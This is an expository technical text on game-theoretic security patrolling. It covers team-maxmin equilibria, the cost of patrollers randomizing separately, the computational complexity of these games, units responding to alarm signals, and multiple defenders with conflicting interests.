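The three coverages in each row add up to 2 minus the last column, so coverage is lost only when both patrollers stand at the same site. Patrollers who choose independently can rule this out only by splitting the sites between them, and three sites don't divide evenly between two people. The best plan limits the overlap to B.

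The same reasoning applies to the seven-site line with a period of 12, which divides into four posts. Two patrollers can still reach the optimal 1/2 by drawing separately if one tosses a coin between two of the posts and the other between the remaining two. Four patrollers take one post each. Three patrollers cannot reach the 3/4 they could reach by coordinating. If each has her own post and sometimes leaves it for the fourth, the best they can do is 0.682, the solution of *p* = 1 − *p*³, where *p* is the probability that a patroller stays at her own post.

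The value of the game is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, which is irrational even though every payoff is 0 or 1. If the patrollers could plan jointly, their best plan would solve a linear program, and a linear program with whole-number data has a rational solution. When they randomize separately, their probabilities are multiplied together, which gives a squared term and leads to √5. The difference is negligible in practice, since patrollers who use 8/13 instead of the exact number lose less than 0.003.

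Hansen, Hansen and colleagues (2008), in *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values*, described the same game from the attacker's side, with a success probability of (3 − √5)/2, and worked out when the value of a game can be irrational. If the attacker has only two options and there are only two possible payoffs, the value is always rational. With three possible payoffs, it can be irrational even when the attacker has two options. Suppose an attack fails only if both patrollers are at the site, and stopping it is worth 1 at the first site and 2 at the second. Each patroller should then go to the first site with probability 2 − √2, or 0.586, and the value is 6 − 4√2, or 0.343. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016), in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, corrected Hansen and colleagues' version of this example, which had the signs of the payoffs reversed.

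### An equilibrium that is not the team's best

The plan with coverage 5/9 is also part of a Nash equilibrium if both patrollers can go to any site. Suppose the attacker also picks his site at random. Neither patroller can gain by changing only her own probabilities, because every site gives her the same expected payoff, and the attacker has no reason to change because every site has the same coverage. The patrollers would have to change their probabilities together to reach a coverage of 0.618.

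Basilico, Celli and colleagues show that a bad equilibrium can give the team a payoff of zero. Suppose there are two equal sites, and an attack fails only if both patrollers are present. If each patroller tosses a coin to choose a site, they stop the attack with probability 1/4, which is the team-maxmin value. But it is also an equilibrium for both patrollers to always stand at site 1 and the attacker to always strike site 2, because neither patroller can stop the attack by moving to site 2 alone.

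In the best equilibrium of the three-site game, the attacker strikes B with probability 0.447 and each end with probability 0.276. Each patroller is then indifferent between her end site and B, given what the other does. But the two could do better by changing together. If they always guarded A and B, they would stop 72.4% of these attacks. To keep a team that can respond in this way from stopping more than 2/3 of attacks, the attacker has to strike each site with equal probability.

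The order of moves therefore matters, even though the two sides' interests are exactly opposed. A team that must fix its probabilities first can guarantee 0.618. If the attacker had to fix his first, the team could guarantee 2/3, because it could then choose two sites in advance without random draws. For a lone patroller, the two numbers are always equal. *Computational Game Solving* (2021), a set of lecture notes, lists the loss of this equality as one of the main drawbacks of the team-maxmin equilibrium. The lower number applies to a patrol that the attacker can study.

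### How much a team can lose

In the three-site example, a shared draw improves the result by a factor of only 1.078. The factor can be much larger if patrollers have to act together. Suppose there are *m* sites and an attack fails only if all *k* patrollers are at the attacked site. With a shared draw, they all go to the same random site, which is the attacked one with probability 1/*m*. With separate draws, their best strategy is to choose every site with equal probability, and they all go to the attacked site with probability 1/*m*ᵏ. The shared draw is better by a factor of *m*ᵏ⁻¹.

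Basilico, Celli and colleagues prove that no game with non-negative payoffs and *m* options per player has a larger factor. They convert the best joint plan into separate plans. Patroller 1 keeps her overall probabilities from the joint plan, and each of the others picks evenly among the options she uses in it. Any combination with probability *q* under the joint plan now has probability at least *q*/*m*ᵏ⁻¹, so the team keeps at least 1/*m*ᵏ⁻¹ of its payoff.

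When one patroller is enough to stop an attack and all sites are equally valuable, the factor is at most *e*/(*e* − 1), or about 1.582, however many patrollers and sites there are. Jiang and colleagues prove this by starting from an optimal joint plan in which no two patrollers guard the same site at once. Each patroller then chooses independently, with the same probabilities as in the joint plan. A site that was covered with probability *s* under the joint plan is now covered with probability at least 1 − *e*⁻ˢ, which is at least 63% of *s*.

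They don't know whether any game reaches 1.582, but they can get close to 4/3 by making the three-site example longer. There are *k* patrollers and *k* + 1 sites in a row, and each patroller can guard either of two neighbouring sites. Choosing the probabilities so that all sites have the same coverage gives these values:

| Patrollers | Sites | Joint draw | Separate draws | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
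| 2 | 3 | 0.667 | 0.618 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.800 | 0.692 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.909 | 0.735 | 1.24 |

The joint value approaches 1 as the row gets longer, but the value with separate draws stays below 3/4. To reach 3/4, patroller 1 would have to be at site 1 at least three quarters of the time, and so at site 2 at most half the time. Patroller 2 would then have to be at site 2 at least half the time to bring that site's coverage up to 3/4, and so could be at site 3 at most half the time. The same reasoning applies at each site along the row. Only one patroller can reach the last site, and she would be there at most half the time, which is less than the 3/4 required.

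If the sites can differ in value, the advantage of a joint draw over separate draws has no upper limit. Jiang and colleagues keep the three sites but make an attack on B disastrous for the defenders, whether or not B is guarded, and very tempting to the attacker if B might be empty, so someone must always be there. At A and C the defenders get 1 if the attack succeeds and some larger number *x* if they stop it. With a joint draw, one coin toss puts either patroller 1 at A and patroller 2 at B, or patroller 1 at B and patroller 2 at C. Each end is then guarded half the time, and the team gets (1 + *x*)/2. With separate draws, B is sure to be guarded only if one patroller never leaves it. The attacker then attacks the end she would have guarded, and the team gets 1, however large *x* is.

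These comparisons assume that the patrollers at least choose their probabilities together. Jiang and colleagues also consider agencies that plan one after another, each taking account of earlier plans but ignoring later ones. Their example has two groups of *k* equal sites. Patroller 1 can guard the whole first group or any single site in the second, and patroller 2 can do the reverse. If they plan together, each guards her own group and every site is safe without any randomness. If patroller 1 plans alone, she spreads herself evenly over her *k* + 1 options, since otherwise some site would have less protection. Patroller 2 then does the same, and no site has coverage above 2/(*k* + 1). With nine sites in each group, coverage is therefore at most 20%, compared with 100% when they plan together.

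To see how often such losses arise in practice, Jiang and colleagues simulated two patrol boats with separate home bases on a map of Boston's port. They drew the values of the sites at random 100 times for each limit on patrol time. When the sites had similar values, drawing the boats' patrols separately reduced the payoff very little, and the average ratio of joint to separate payoff was at most 1.038. The highest average was 1.434 when the sites that both boats could reach were much more attractive to the attacker than the others. When the agencies planned one after the other, in the worse order, the highest averages in these two cases were 1.749 and 3.347. The losses were small when patrols were short, because the boats' routes hardly overlapped, and fell again when patrols were long enough to cover everything.

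Basilico, Celli and colleagues found similarly modest losses in games with random payoffs between 0 and 1. For two teammates with many options the ratio settled at about 1.15, far below the theoretical maximum. A random table of payoffs rarely requires the members to match each other exactly, which is probably why. In one family of structured games, a model of price competition, the loss seemed to grow with the number of options. (The next section gives the measured loss for units that answer an alarm.)

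All of this concerns a single round of choices. If the patrollers choose repeatedly, small risks of a mismatch add up. *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes two robots that must push an object through a sliding door. In each round the door is open on the left or on the right, and each robot pushes left or right. If both push towards the open side, they succeed. If both push towards the closed side, nothing happens and they try again. If they push in different directions, the object breaks.

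With a shared coin they never push in different directions, so they eventually succeed with probability 1. With separate coins, each round ends in success with probability 1/4, no change with probability 1/4 and breakage with probability 1/2. They succeed before a breakage with probability (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3, and Brice and colleagues show that no strategies without shared randomness guarantee a higher probability.

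### Computing a team's plan

A joint plan assigns a probability to every combination of the patrollers' choices. The best one is the solution of a linear program, but the plan can be very long. Five patrollers with 20 options each have 3.2 million combinations, and each extra patroller multiplies that number by 20. If each patroller has a separate plan, the team needs only 100 probabilities. But the attacker's success then depends on products of these probabilities, which makes the problem non-convex, so averaging two good plans can give a bad one.

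In the three-site game, the best separate plan has a mirror image in which patroller 1 goes to C and patroller 2 goes to A, each with probability 0.618. Both plans guarantee 0.618. If each patroller averages her own probabilities over the two plans, she goes to A with probability 0.309, to C with probability 0.309 and to B with probability 0.382. The coverage of A and C then drops to 0.523. Choosing between the two plans with a shared coin toss would keep it at 0.618.

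A natural method is to improve one patroller's probabilities at a time by solving a linear program, and repeat until nothing changes. In the three-site game this gets stuck at once if both patrollers start with equal probabilities, because equal probabilities are already an equilibrium. Basilico, Celli and colleagues tried the method from many random starting points, on games with two to four teammates and up to 150 options per player. It ran on all of them and came close to the best known solution. A general-purpose solver gave better plans but ran out of memory on the largest games. With two teammates, the solver found the optimum, up to rounding, for up to about 15 options each.

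These are averages over random games, and the worst cases are much harder. Hansen and colleagues consider a team of two against one opponent, with payoffs between 0 and 1 and *n* options for each player. They show that it is NP-hard to approximate the team-maxmin value to within 1/*n*ᵟ for any fixed δ > 0. Earlier work had proved this only for the much smaller error 3/*n*². Hansen and colleagues extend it with a simple step, copying every option many times. This increases *n* without changing the value of the game, so an error that was tiny relative to the old *n* is large relative to the new one.

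They also give an algorithm for any fixed error. A patroller loses little if she replaces her best mixture with an even mixture of a few options, about ln *n* divided by twice the square of the error she accepts. The algorithm tries all combinations of such mixtures, which takes time of order *n* to the power log *n*. This is faster than exponential time but slower than polynomial time. Basilico, Celli and colleagues found the algorithm of little use in practice. For two teammates with ten options each and an error of 0.1, it would have to try more than 2⁸⁷ combinations.

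Eickmeyer, Hansen and Verbin (2012), in *Approximating the minmax value of 3-player games within a constant*, give evidence that no fast algorithm for team games can have an error below about 0.19. They show that such an algorithm would provide a fast method for the planted clique problem, which is to tell whether someone has secretly linked a small group of points in a large random network all to one another. Nobody knows a fast method for this. The constant 0.19 is half of (3 − √5)/2, the attacker's success probability in the three-site game.

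The difficulty of solving the game depends more on the number of attacker options than on the number of patrol options. Hansen and colleagues show that if the attacker has *k* choices, no patroller needs to mix more than *k* of her own. For a fixed small *k*, an algorithm can therefore check all the possible selections in polynomial time, though the exponent grows with *k* and probably has to. A patrol with thousands of possible routes and three sites to protect is in this sense easier than one with a few dozen of each.

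Much of this difficulty remains in repeated games. Brice and colleagues prove that team members need no memory of earlier rounds, even against an opponent with unlimited memory. It is still NP-hard to decide whether a team can exceed a given probability of success. Deciding whether it can succeed with probability 1 is NP-complete if the members draw separately, but takes polynomial time if they share a draw. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (2026) adds that, without a shared draw, the problem is also NP-complete if the team only has to get arbitrarily close to 1, but takes polynomial time if the aim is to avoid bad states forever. The paper lists as future work teams that share only a few random bits, or in which only some members have a common random source.

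### Finding any equilibrium

A team that can't compute its best equilibrium might settle for any equilibrium. This is a different problem, because an equilibrium always exists and the only question is how long it takes to find one. Two complexity classes describe the difficulty.

CLS, short for continuous local search, contains problems solvable by improving a smooth score in small steps until no step helps. Each step is easy to compute, but there may be exponentially many. PPAD contains problems whose solution lies at the end of a path. Each point on the path leads to at most one next point, and a path with a known start must have an end, but it may pass through exponentially many points. Every problem in CLS is also in PPAD. A problem is complete for a class if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class, and researchers believe that no such algorithm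 exists for either class.

When a team faces a single attacker, finding an equilibrium is in CLS. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, proved that the problem is CLS-complete even for a team of two. The difficulty comes entirely from the attacker, because without him two players with the same payoff only have to find the largest number in a table. The proof starts from a version of that two-player game that is known to be hard, in which both players must use identical probabilities. It then adds an attacker who profits whenever the probabilities differ, so the teammates have to make them match.

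This hardness applies to very precise solutions. If each player may still gain some small amount by deviating, a known algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game and in 1 divided by that amount. An error of one in a thousand is feasible, but fifty correct digits may not be. However, such an algorithm may return the equilibrium with coverage 5/9 in the three-site game, or one with value zero in the game where both patrollers must be present. The hardness results for the team-maxmin value still hold because they concern the best equilibrium.

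If the attackers are also a team whose members randomize separately, even an approximate equilibrium is hard to find. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, June 2026) proves that the problem is PPAD-complete with two players on each side, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game where one player's gain need not be another's loss. The result holds even for errors that shrink only polynomially with the size of the game, so the algorithm for a single attacker has no counterpart here unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. Nobody has settled the case in which the error stays fixed as the game grows.

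The result is about equilibria in which no single player gains by deviating. If the patrollers commit to their probabilities and the attackers then respond with a common aim, the attackers lose nothing by being unable to share a random draw. Brice and colleagues note that a best response to known probabilities needs no randomness, so the attackers can agree on one combined attack beforehand and act as a single opponent.

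## Several units answering one alarm

Patrollers in the models so far keep moving because they have no other way to find an attack. Many real places have cameras, sensors or alarmed fences, and a team there must decide how to respond when one goes off. An alarm often covers a wide area, so the team may not know exactly where the attack is. A drone over a wildlife reserve, for example, may spot a pickup truck in a closed zone without showing where the poachers are heading. Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti (2015), in *Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals*, modelled one patroller who answers such an alarm. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2017), in *Coordinating Multiple Defensive Resources in Patrolling Games with Alarm Systems*, extended the model to a team of mobile units and measured how much the team loses if its members can't share a random draw, or can't plan together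 at all.

### The model

The map is a graph on which every link takes one period to cross. Each site *t* has a value π(*t*) between 0 and 1 and an attack duration *d*(*t*). The defender has *m* units. There is one attacker, who sees where all the units are and can wait as long as he likes before he strikes. (A later section turns to *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (2018), where one patroller faces several attacks.)

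As soon as the attacker strikes site *t*, the alarm system gives one of several signals. Both sides know the probability of each signal for each site. If a unit reaches the site within *d*(*t*) periods, the defender gets 1 and the attacker gets 0. Otherwise the attacker gets π(*t*) and the defender gets 1 − π(*t*). The payoffs always add up to 1, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game.

The 2015 paper gives an example with four sites and five signals. An attack on site 1 sets off signal 2 with probability 0.6 and each of the other signals with probability 0.1. Sites 2, 3 and 4 follow the same pattern, with signals 3, 4 and 5 respectively as the most likely. If the attacker is equally likely to strike any site, the probability that site 1 is under attack after signal 2 is 2/3. Signal 1 is equally likely for every site, so it gives no information about where the attack is.

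In a small example, five places, A, P, B, Q and C, stand in a row, one step apart. A, B and C are sites worth 1, and P and Q are only places where a unit can stand. An attack takes one period, every attack sets off the same signal, and the defender has two units.

### Why the units should stand still

Suppose the units wait at P and Q. When the alarm sounds, the first can reach A or B in time and the second can reach B or C, so they have the same options as the two patrollers at three sites in the previous section. With a joint draw, they stop any attack with probability 2/3.

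Now suppose the second unit sometimes patrols C. The attacker waits until he sees it there. Only the first unit can then reach A or B, and it can't reach both, so one of them has at most a 1/2 chance of protection. Patrolling has lowered the team's guarantee from 2/3 to 1/2.

For each arrangement of the units, the best response to an alarm gives the defender a certain payoff. A patient attacker who can see the units waits to strike until their patrol reaches the arrangement with the lowest payoff, so the defender does best to keep them in the arrangement with the highest payoff. Patrolling has no offsetting advantage, because the alarm already reports every attack.

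This relies on an alarm that never misses an attack, because units that wait for a signal can't stop an attack that doesn't trigger one. Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti show that a single patroller should still stand still if the alarm misses attacks, up to a certain rate. If it misses a share α of attacks, standing still gives 1 − α times the payoff of the best post. A patroller who moves must visit at least one other place, so she can't get more than the payoff of the second-best post. In one of their examples, the best and second-best posts have payoffs of 1 and 1/2, so she should stand still even if the alarm misses half of all attacks. When misses are frequent enough, they note, a patroller does better to cycle through several sites while she waits for a signal, and finding the best strategy becomes PSPACE-hard.

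False alarms are harder to handle because they can draw units away from good posts, so a patroller might want to answer only some alarms. Both papers leave this case open.

### Covering routes

When the alarm sounds, each unit leaves its post along a route, which is a sequence of sites joined by shortest paths. A covering route reaches every site on it within that site's attack duration, counted from the alarm. In the small case, P to A is a covering route. P to A to B is not, because the unit reaches B after three periods and the attack takes one. It would be a covering route if attacks took three periods.

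The defender randomizes over covering routes. The outcome depends only on which sites a route covers, so she needs just one route for each set of sites covered, and she can drop any set contained in a larger one.

Finding these sets is the hard part. Suppose there are *n* sites, every attack takes *n* periods, and the unit starts one step away from every site. To reach them all in time, it must visit each exactly once, without detours. Deciding whether such a path exists is the Hamiltonian path problem, which is NP-complete. The running time of the exact algorithm in the 2015 paper roughly doubles with each extra site, and on hard test maps the algorithm was too slow beyond about 16 sites.

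On a line or a ring the problem is easy, because the set of sites a unit reaches depends only on how far it goes each way, which leaves at most about *n*² sets. On trees with many branches it is NP-hard. Knowing a route that reaches every site in time from one post doesn't help much with the post next to it, where deciding whether such a route exists is still NP-complete.

### The smallest team that can reach every site

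A defender usually wants every site to be within reach of at least one unit. Basilico and colleagues call an arrangement of posts with this property a covering placement and look for the smallest one. The small case needs two units. If attacks took three periods, one unit at B would be enough to cover every site. But it could reach only one end in time, so it would stop attacks on A and C only half the time, whereas two units at P and Q would stop every attack. The smallest covering placement may therefore protect some sites poorly.

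On a general map this is the set cover problem. Each place to stand corresponds to the set of sites that a unit can reach from there in time, and the defender wants the fewest sets that together include every site. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always come within a fixed factor of the smallest number, even if every place is a site and every attack takes one period. The usual greedy method repeatedly picks the place that reaches the most sites not yet covered. Its worst-case error grows with the logarithm of the number of sites, but in tests with up to 500 sites its average error was less than 5%. An exact integer program solved maps of 500 places within an hour.

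A fast exact algorithm exists for trees. It works from the tips of the branches towards the root and delays placing each unit for as long as it can, because a unit closer to the root can serve more branches. At each site it tracks either the distance to the nearest unit or how close a unit must be to reach everything below in time.

In an example building, a hall H leads to two rooms, W and E. Room W leads to two storerooms, W1 and W2, and room E leads to one, E1.

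| Site | Attack duration | What the algorithm works out | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 1 | Needs a unit within 0 steps of W | Wait |
| W2 | 2 | Needs a unit within 1 step of W | Wait |
| W | 2 | The strictest need is 0 steps from W | Place a unit at W |
| E1 | 3 | Needs a unit within 2 steps of E | Wait |
| E | 2 | The strictest need is 2 steps from E, or 1 step from H | Wait |
| H | 1 | The unit at W is 1 step away, which is close enough for H and for everything on E's side | Done |

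One unit at W is enough. If an attack on E1 took two periods, E's side would need a unit at H, so the algorithm would place a second one there. For a ring, the defender can cut it at each link in turn, solve each resulting line and keep the best answer.

### Three levels of coordination

Once the units have their posts, they need a way to choose their routes. Let *q*(*t*) be the probability that at least one unit reaches site *t* in time. The attacker strikes where π(*t*)(1 − *q*(*t*)) is largest, and the defender wants to make that maximum as small as possible. Basilico and colleagues compare three ways to do this.

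With full coordination, one random draw picks a joint route, which is one covering route for each unit. If σ(*r*) is the probability of joint route *r*, then

*q*(*t*) = the sum of σ(*r*) over all joint routes *r* in which some unit reaches *t*.

This suits police cars in radio contact with a control room.

With partial coordination, the units choose their probabilities together but draw separately, so the solution is the team-maxmin equilibrium of the previous section. Let *c*ᵢ(*t*) be the total probability of those routes of unit *i* that reach *t*. Then

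*q*(*t*) = 1 − (1 − *c*₁(*t*))(1 − *c*₂(*t*))…(1 − *c*ₘ(*t*)).

Basilico and colleagues have in mind units that must keep radio silence. Such units could still benefit from a joint draw if they made it before setting out and kept it secret, so partial coordination actually describes teams that can't make such a draw.

With no coordination, the formula for *q*(*t*) is the same, but each unit chooses its probabilities as if it were alone. It considers only the sites it can reach and makes the worst outcome among them as good as possible. The attacker knows what all the units do.

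| Coordination | Protection of A | Protection of B | Protection of C | Chance of stopping the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Partial | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| None | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In these figures for the small case, the first two rows match the three-site game. Without a common plan, each unit goes to B half the time because it doesn't know that the other also protects B, so the ends get too little protection.

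### Computing the plans

A large team has too many combinations of routes to list them all. Fortunately, some optimal joint plan uses no more of them than there are sites. The algorithm therefore builds up a short list of joint routes, a technique known as row generation:

1. Start with any one joint route.
2. Solve the game in which the team may use only the routes on the list. This gives the attacker's best probabilities against the list.
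3. Find the joint route that does best against those probabilities, out of all possible ones.
4. If it is new, add it to the list and go back to step 2. If it is already there, stop, because no joint route outside the list would do better.

In the small case the algorithm needs three rounds. "A+B" means that the first unit goes to A and the second to B.

| Round | Joint routes on the list | Attacker's best probabilities | Team's chance of success | Best response |
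|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A+B | Always C | 0 | A+C |
| 2 | A+B, A+C | B and C, 1/2 each | 1/2 | B+C |
| 3 | A+B, A+C, B+C | A, B and C, 1/3 each | 2/3 | Nothing beats 2/3, so stop |

Step 3 is the bottleneck. Each site's weight is its value times the probability that the attacker strikes there, and the team wants to choose one route for each unit so that the sites they reach have the largest total weight. This is NP-hard even when all the routes are already listed. If every unit has the same list, deciding whether *m* units can reach all the sites is set cover again, with each route treated as the set of sites it reaches.

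A fast method always achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best total. One way to show why this is possible starts by letting each unit divide itself among routes, taking, for example, 0.3 of one and 0.7 of another. A linear program solves this easier problem quickly, and its total is at least as large as the true best. Each unit then picks one route at random, using its fractions as probabilities. By the calculation behind the 1.582 bound of Jiang and colleagues, the random routes reach at least 63% of the best total on average. *Multi–resource defensive strategies for patrolling games with alarm systems* (Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti, 2016), an earlier version of the work, used this kind of rounding as a heuristic. On maps of up to 120 sites, its results differed from the exact algorithm's by less than 1% on average.

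The 2017 paper instead uses a local search from Filmus and Ward's *Monotone Submodular Maximization over a Matroid via Non-Oblivious Local Search* (2012). The search starts with a greedy choice of routes, then changes one unit's route at a time as long as a score improves. The score gives extra weight to sites that several units reach, because such a site stays safe if one of those units changes its route. The method works for any total to which each new route adds less when more routes have already been chosen. Filmus and Ward cite a proof by Vondrák that no method can guarantee a better ratio for all such totals if it can only look up the total for one selection at a time. *Deterministic Algorithm and Faster Algorithm for Submodular Maximization* (2024) gets arbitrarily close to the same ratio without random choices. The best earlier method that made no random choices guaranteed 0.5008.

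The 63% guarantee for the single step also holds for the whole plan. If the approximate step returns a joint route that is already on the list, that route does no better than the team's current value against the attacker's current probabilities. The best possible joint route can then achieve at most 1/0.63 times the current value, and the value of the full game can't be higher than that. So the plan on the list secures at least 63% of the full value, provided that the algorithm has time to finish.

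Partial coordination needs a different method because the problem is non-convex. The program is still compact, with one constraint per site and one probability for each route of each unit. Basilico and colleagues used a general solver that searches for the global optimum. If it runs out of time, it returns the best plan found so far and a bound on how much better any other plan could be. The case with no coordination is the easiest, requiring one small linear program per unit.

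### What the tests found

Basilico and colleagues generated random maps after talking to experts from the Italian National Police. The maps had 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 or 120 sites, with 50 maps of each size and an average of three links per site. Attacks took three periods on maps with 20 or 40 sites, four on maps with 60 or 80, and five on maps with 100 or 120. These short attacks kept the routes short enough for the exact route-finding algorithm to handle. The value of each site was random, and a single signal covered the whole map. The team always had the smallest number of units that could reach every site, and each algorithm had a 60-minute time limit.

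For full coordination, the approximation with the 63% guarantee achieved more than 99% of the optimum wherever the optimum was known. An exact integer program for step 3 found the optimum within an hour on maps of up to 60 sites, but did far worse than the approximation on maps of 80 or more. For partial coordination, the solver found the optimum within an hour on maps of up to 40 sites, and the approximation was again within 1% of the optimum wherever it was known.

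Drawing routes separately made the team's results only negligibly worse than drawing them jointly, while planning without any coordination was extremely inefficient. At 100 sites the separate plans did better than the joint ones. Optimal joint plans can't do worse, since a team that draws jointly can always copy separate draws, but the algorithm for joint plans had run out of time. The comparison between separate and joint plans is therefore exact only on the smaller maps, where joint plans were also much faster to compute.

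The 2016 version includes a test with larger teams, on maps of 80 sites with four posts and up to five units at each post. Coordination still helped, and separate draws still gave good results.

The loss is small partly because, under the rules of the game, one unit is enough to stop an attack and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. Under these two conditions, the bound of 1.582 for equally valuable sites also holds for sites of any value because, by the same argument, every site keeps at least 63% of its protection.

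The tests' payoff measure also makes the loss look smaller, because the defender gets 1 − π(*t*) even when an attack succeeds. If the three sites in the small case were worth 1/2 each, her payoff would be 0.833 with a joint draw and 0.809 with separate draws, a drop of 3%. The attacker's expected gain would rise by 15%, from 0.167 to 0.191.

The same bound doesn't hold for units that plan alone. In the previous section's example with two groups of nine sites, two such units would give each site only 19% protection, compared with 100% under a common plan.

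Basilico and colleagues warn that the loss from separate draws is not negligible in every game. The large losses in the previous section came from games that break one of the two conditions, either because several units had to arrive together or because the two sides valued the sites differently. In the games with random payoffs that Basilico and colleagues studied in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, the average loss also rose with each additional team member.

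## Defenders with separate interests

The units that answer an alarm share the same goal even if they can't coordinate, but police forces, companies and states that guard the same area often have different goals. Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge (2018) give the example of the waters between Singapore, Indonesia and Malaysia, where several countries act against oil theft. Every country wants the thieves caught, but each would rather they strike in another country's waters than in its own.

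### Two police forces and three sites

*Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders* introduces the model. Each defender has a number of guards and can place them at any site. She chooses the probability that each site has one of her guards, and these probabilities add up to at most her number of guards. The defenders choose their probabilities at the same time and draw their guards' placements independently, so the coverage of a site is calculated from these probabilities as it is for alarm units with partial coordination.

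The attacker knows the coverage of every site and strikes where his expected gain is largest. Each defender has two payoffs for each site, one if the attack there fails and a lower one if it succeeds. All defenders therefore want every attack to fail, but they may disagree about which site they least want attacked.

Suppose the city police and the harbour police have one guard each. The attacker gains 1 from a successful attack on any of three sites: a market in the city (A), a warehouse in the harbour (B) and a ferry terminal that both forces use (M).

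| Site attacked | City police, attack fails / succeeds | Harbour police, attack fails / succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 / 0 | 2.5 / 2 |
| M | 1.5 / 1 | 1.5 / 1 |
| B | 2.5 / 2 | 0.5 / 0 |

The city police would rather see a successful attack on M than a failed one on A, so what matters most to them is where the attacker goes. If both forces start by spreading their guard evenly and then take turns to adjust, each adjustment pushes the attacker onto the other force's site:

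| Step | City guard's time at A, M, B | Harbour guard's time at A, M, B | Coverage of A, M, B | Attacker strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both spread evenly | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.56, 0.56, 0.56 | Any site |
| City police abandon B | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 | B |
| Harbour police abandon A | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0, 0.44, 0.56 | 0.50, 0.72, 0.56 | A |
| City police add to A | 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 0, 0.44, 0.56 | 0.60, 0.66, 0.56 | B |
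| Harbour police add to B | 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 0, 0.39, 0.61 | 0.60, 0.63, 0.61 | A |
| Equilibrium | 0.618, 0.382, 0 | 0, 0.382, 0.618 | 0.618, 0.618, 0.618 | M |

The contest ends when neither force has enough guard time to push the attacker onto the other's site. To push him onto B, the city police would need to raise the guard time at both A and M above 0.618, which takes more than one guard. The attacker then strikes M, and each force gets 1.309. If he were about to strike A, the city police could draw him to M by slightly reducing their guard time there, and the harbour police could do the same if he were about to strike B.

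The coverage is the same as for two patrollers who share a goal but randomize separately over three sites. In this example, the conflict of interest determines where the attack lands but doesn't lower anyone's protection.

### The Nash–Stackelberg equilibrium

Gan and colleagues call this outcome a Nash–Stackelberg equilibrium. The defenders play a Nash equilibrium among themselves, and the attacker observes their probabilities and responds, as in a Stackelberg game. When a defender considers changing her probabilities, she takes into account how the attacker would respond.

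Ties between sites make an exact equilibrium awkward to define. At equilibrium the attacker usually finds several sites equally attractive, because otherwise some defender would move guards from an overprotected site to the one under attack. With a single defender, the usual assumption is that the attacker picks the tied site the defender prefers, since the defender could draw the attack there anyway by guarding that site very slightly less. This assumption fails when two defenders prefer different tied sites, because the attacker can't break the tie in favor of both. If each defender slightly reduced its guard on the site it cared about least, the result could be far from an equilibrium.

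Gan and colleagues therefore assume that each defender expects an attack on whichever tied site is worst for her. Under this assumption, an exact equilibrium may not exist. When all three sites are tied at 0.618, the city police expect an attack on A, so they gain by slightly reducing their time at M. Halving the reduction would gain them more, and halving it again would gain them more still, so there is no best reduction. Gan and colleagues show that deciding whether a game has an exact equilibrium is NP-hard.

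Approximate equilibria are much easier to find. If every defender prefers failed attacks to successful ones at every site, then for any ε > 0 there is a set of strategies from which nobody can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. As ε shrinks, these strategies can approach a limit, like the last row of the table above. An algorithm can compute such a limit to any precision in polynomial time.

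The algorithm guesses a common level of coverage (or, if the sites differ in value to the attacker, a common level of expected gain). The defenders then take turns assigning guards. Each starts with the site where she most fears an attack, moves to the next when a site reaches the level, and stops when she runs out of guards. In the example, a guess of 0.60 leaves the harbour police with 0.07 of a guard to spare, and a guess of 0.65 leaves them 0.11 short. A binary search finds the right level, 0.618. The result is stable because each defender guards only sites that she fears at least as much as the last one filled, so removing guards can only draw the attacker to a site that she fears at least as much.

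If the payoffs overlap, a defender's ranking of the sites can change with the coverage, so the level the algorithm finds may be inconsistent with the ranking it started from. Gan and colleagues prove that a consistent level always exists, although the defenders may have to place some guards by one ranking and the rest by another.

### Paying to send the attacker next door

The number of guards is fixed in this model, but if defenders must pay for protection, displacement can also make them buy too much of it. Suppose two companies own one building each. A successful attack costs the owner 10 and a full-time guard costs 6, with part-time guarding priced in proportion. The attacker strikes the less guarded building, or picks one at random if they are equally guarded. With no guards, each company expects to lose 5. But either can send the attacker next door by paying for a few hours of guarding,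 and the other can send him back by paying for slightly more. They keep adding hours until both have full-time guards. Every attack then fails, but each company pays 6, which is more than the 5 it expected to lose without guards.

Lou and Vorobeychik (2015), in *Equilibrium Analysis of Multi-Defender Security Games*, found that defenders often overprotect their sites in all three models they studied. In this line of work, each defender guards only her own sites. The price of anarchy compares the defenders' total result at equilibrium with the best they could achieve together. It has no upper limit in the simpler models, but in the most general one it usually approaches a constant as the number of defenders grows. Gan and colleagues left the price of anarchy in their own model open.

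Defenders can also lose a lot without any conflict of interest, as Jiang and colleagues show for agencies that plan one after another. They also prove that if all sites are equally valuable and every agency can guard any site, the loss factor grows at most in proportion to the number of sites one agency can guard at once.

### Pooling the guards

As in a team with one goal, defenders who randomize separately waste guards whenever two of them choose the same site. Gan, Elkind and colleagues (2020) asked in *Mechanism Design for Defense Coordination in Security Games* whether defenders with different interests could hand their guards to a central authority that allocates them jointly.

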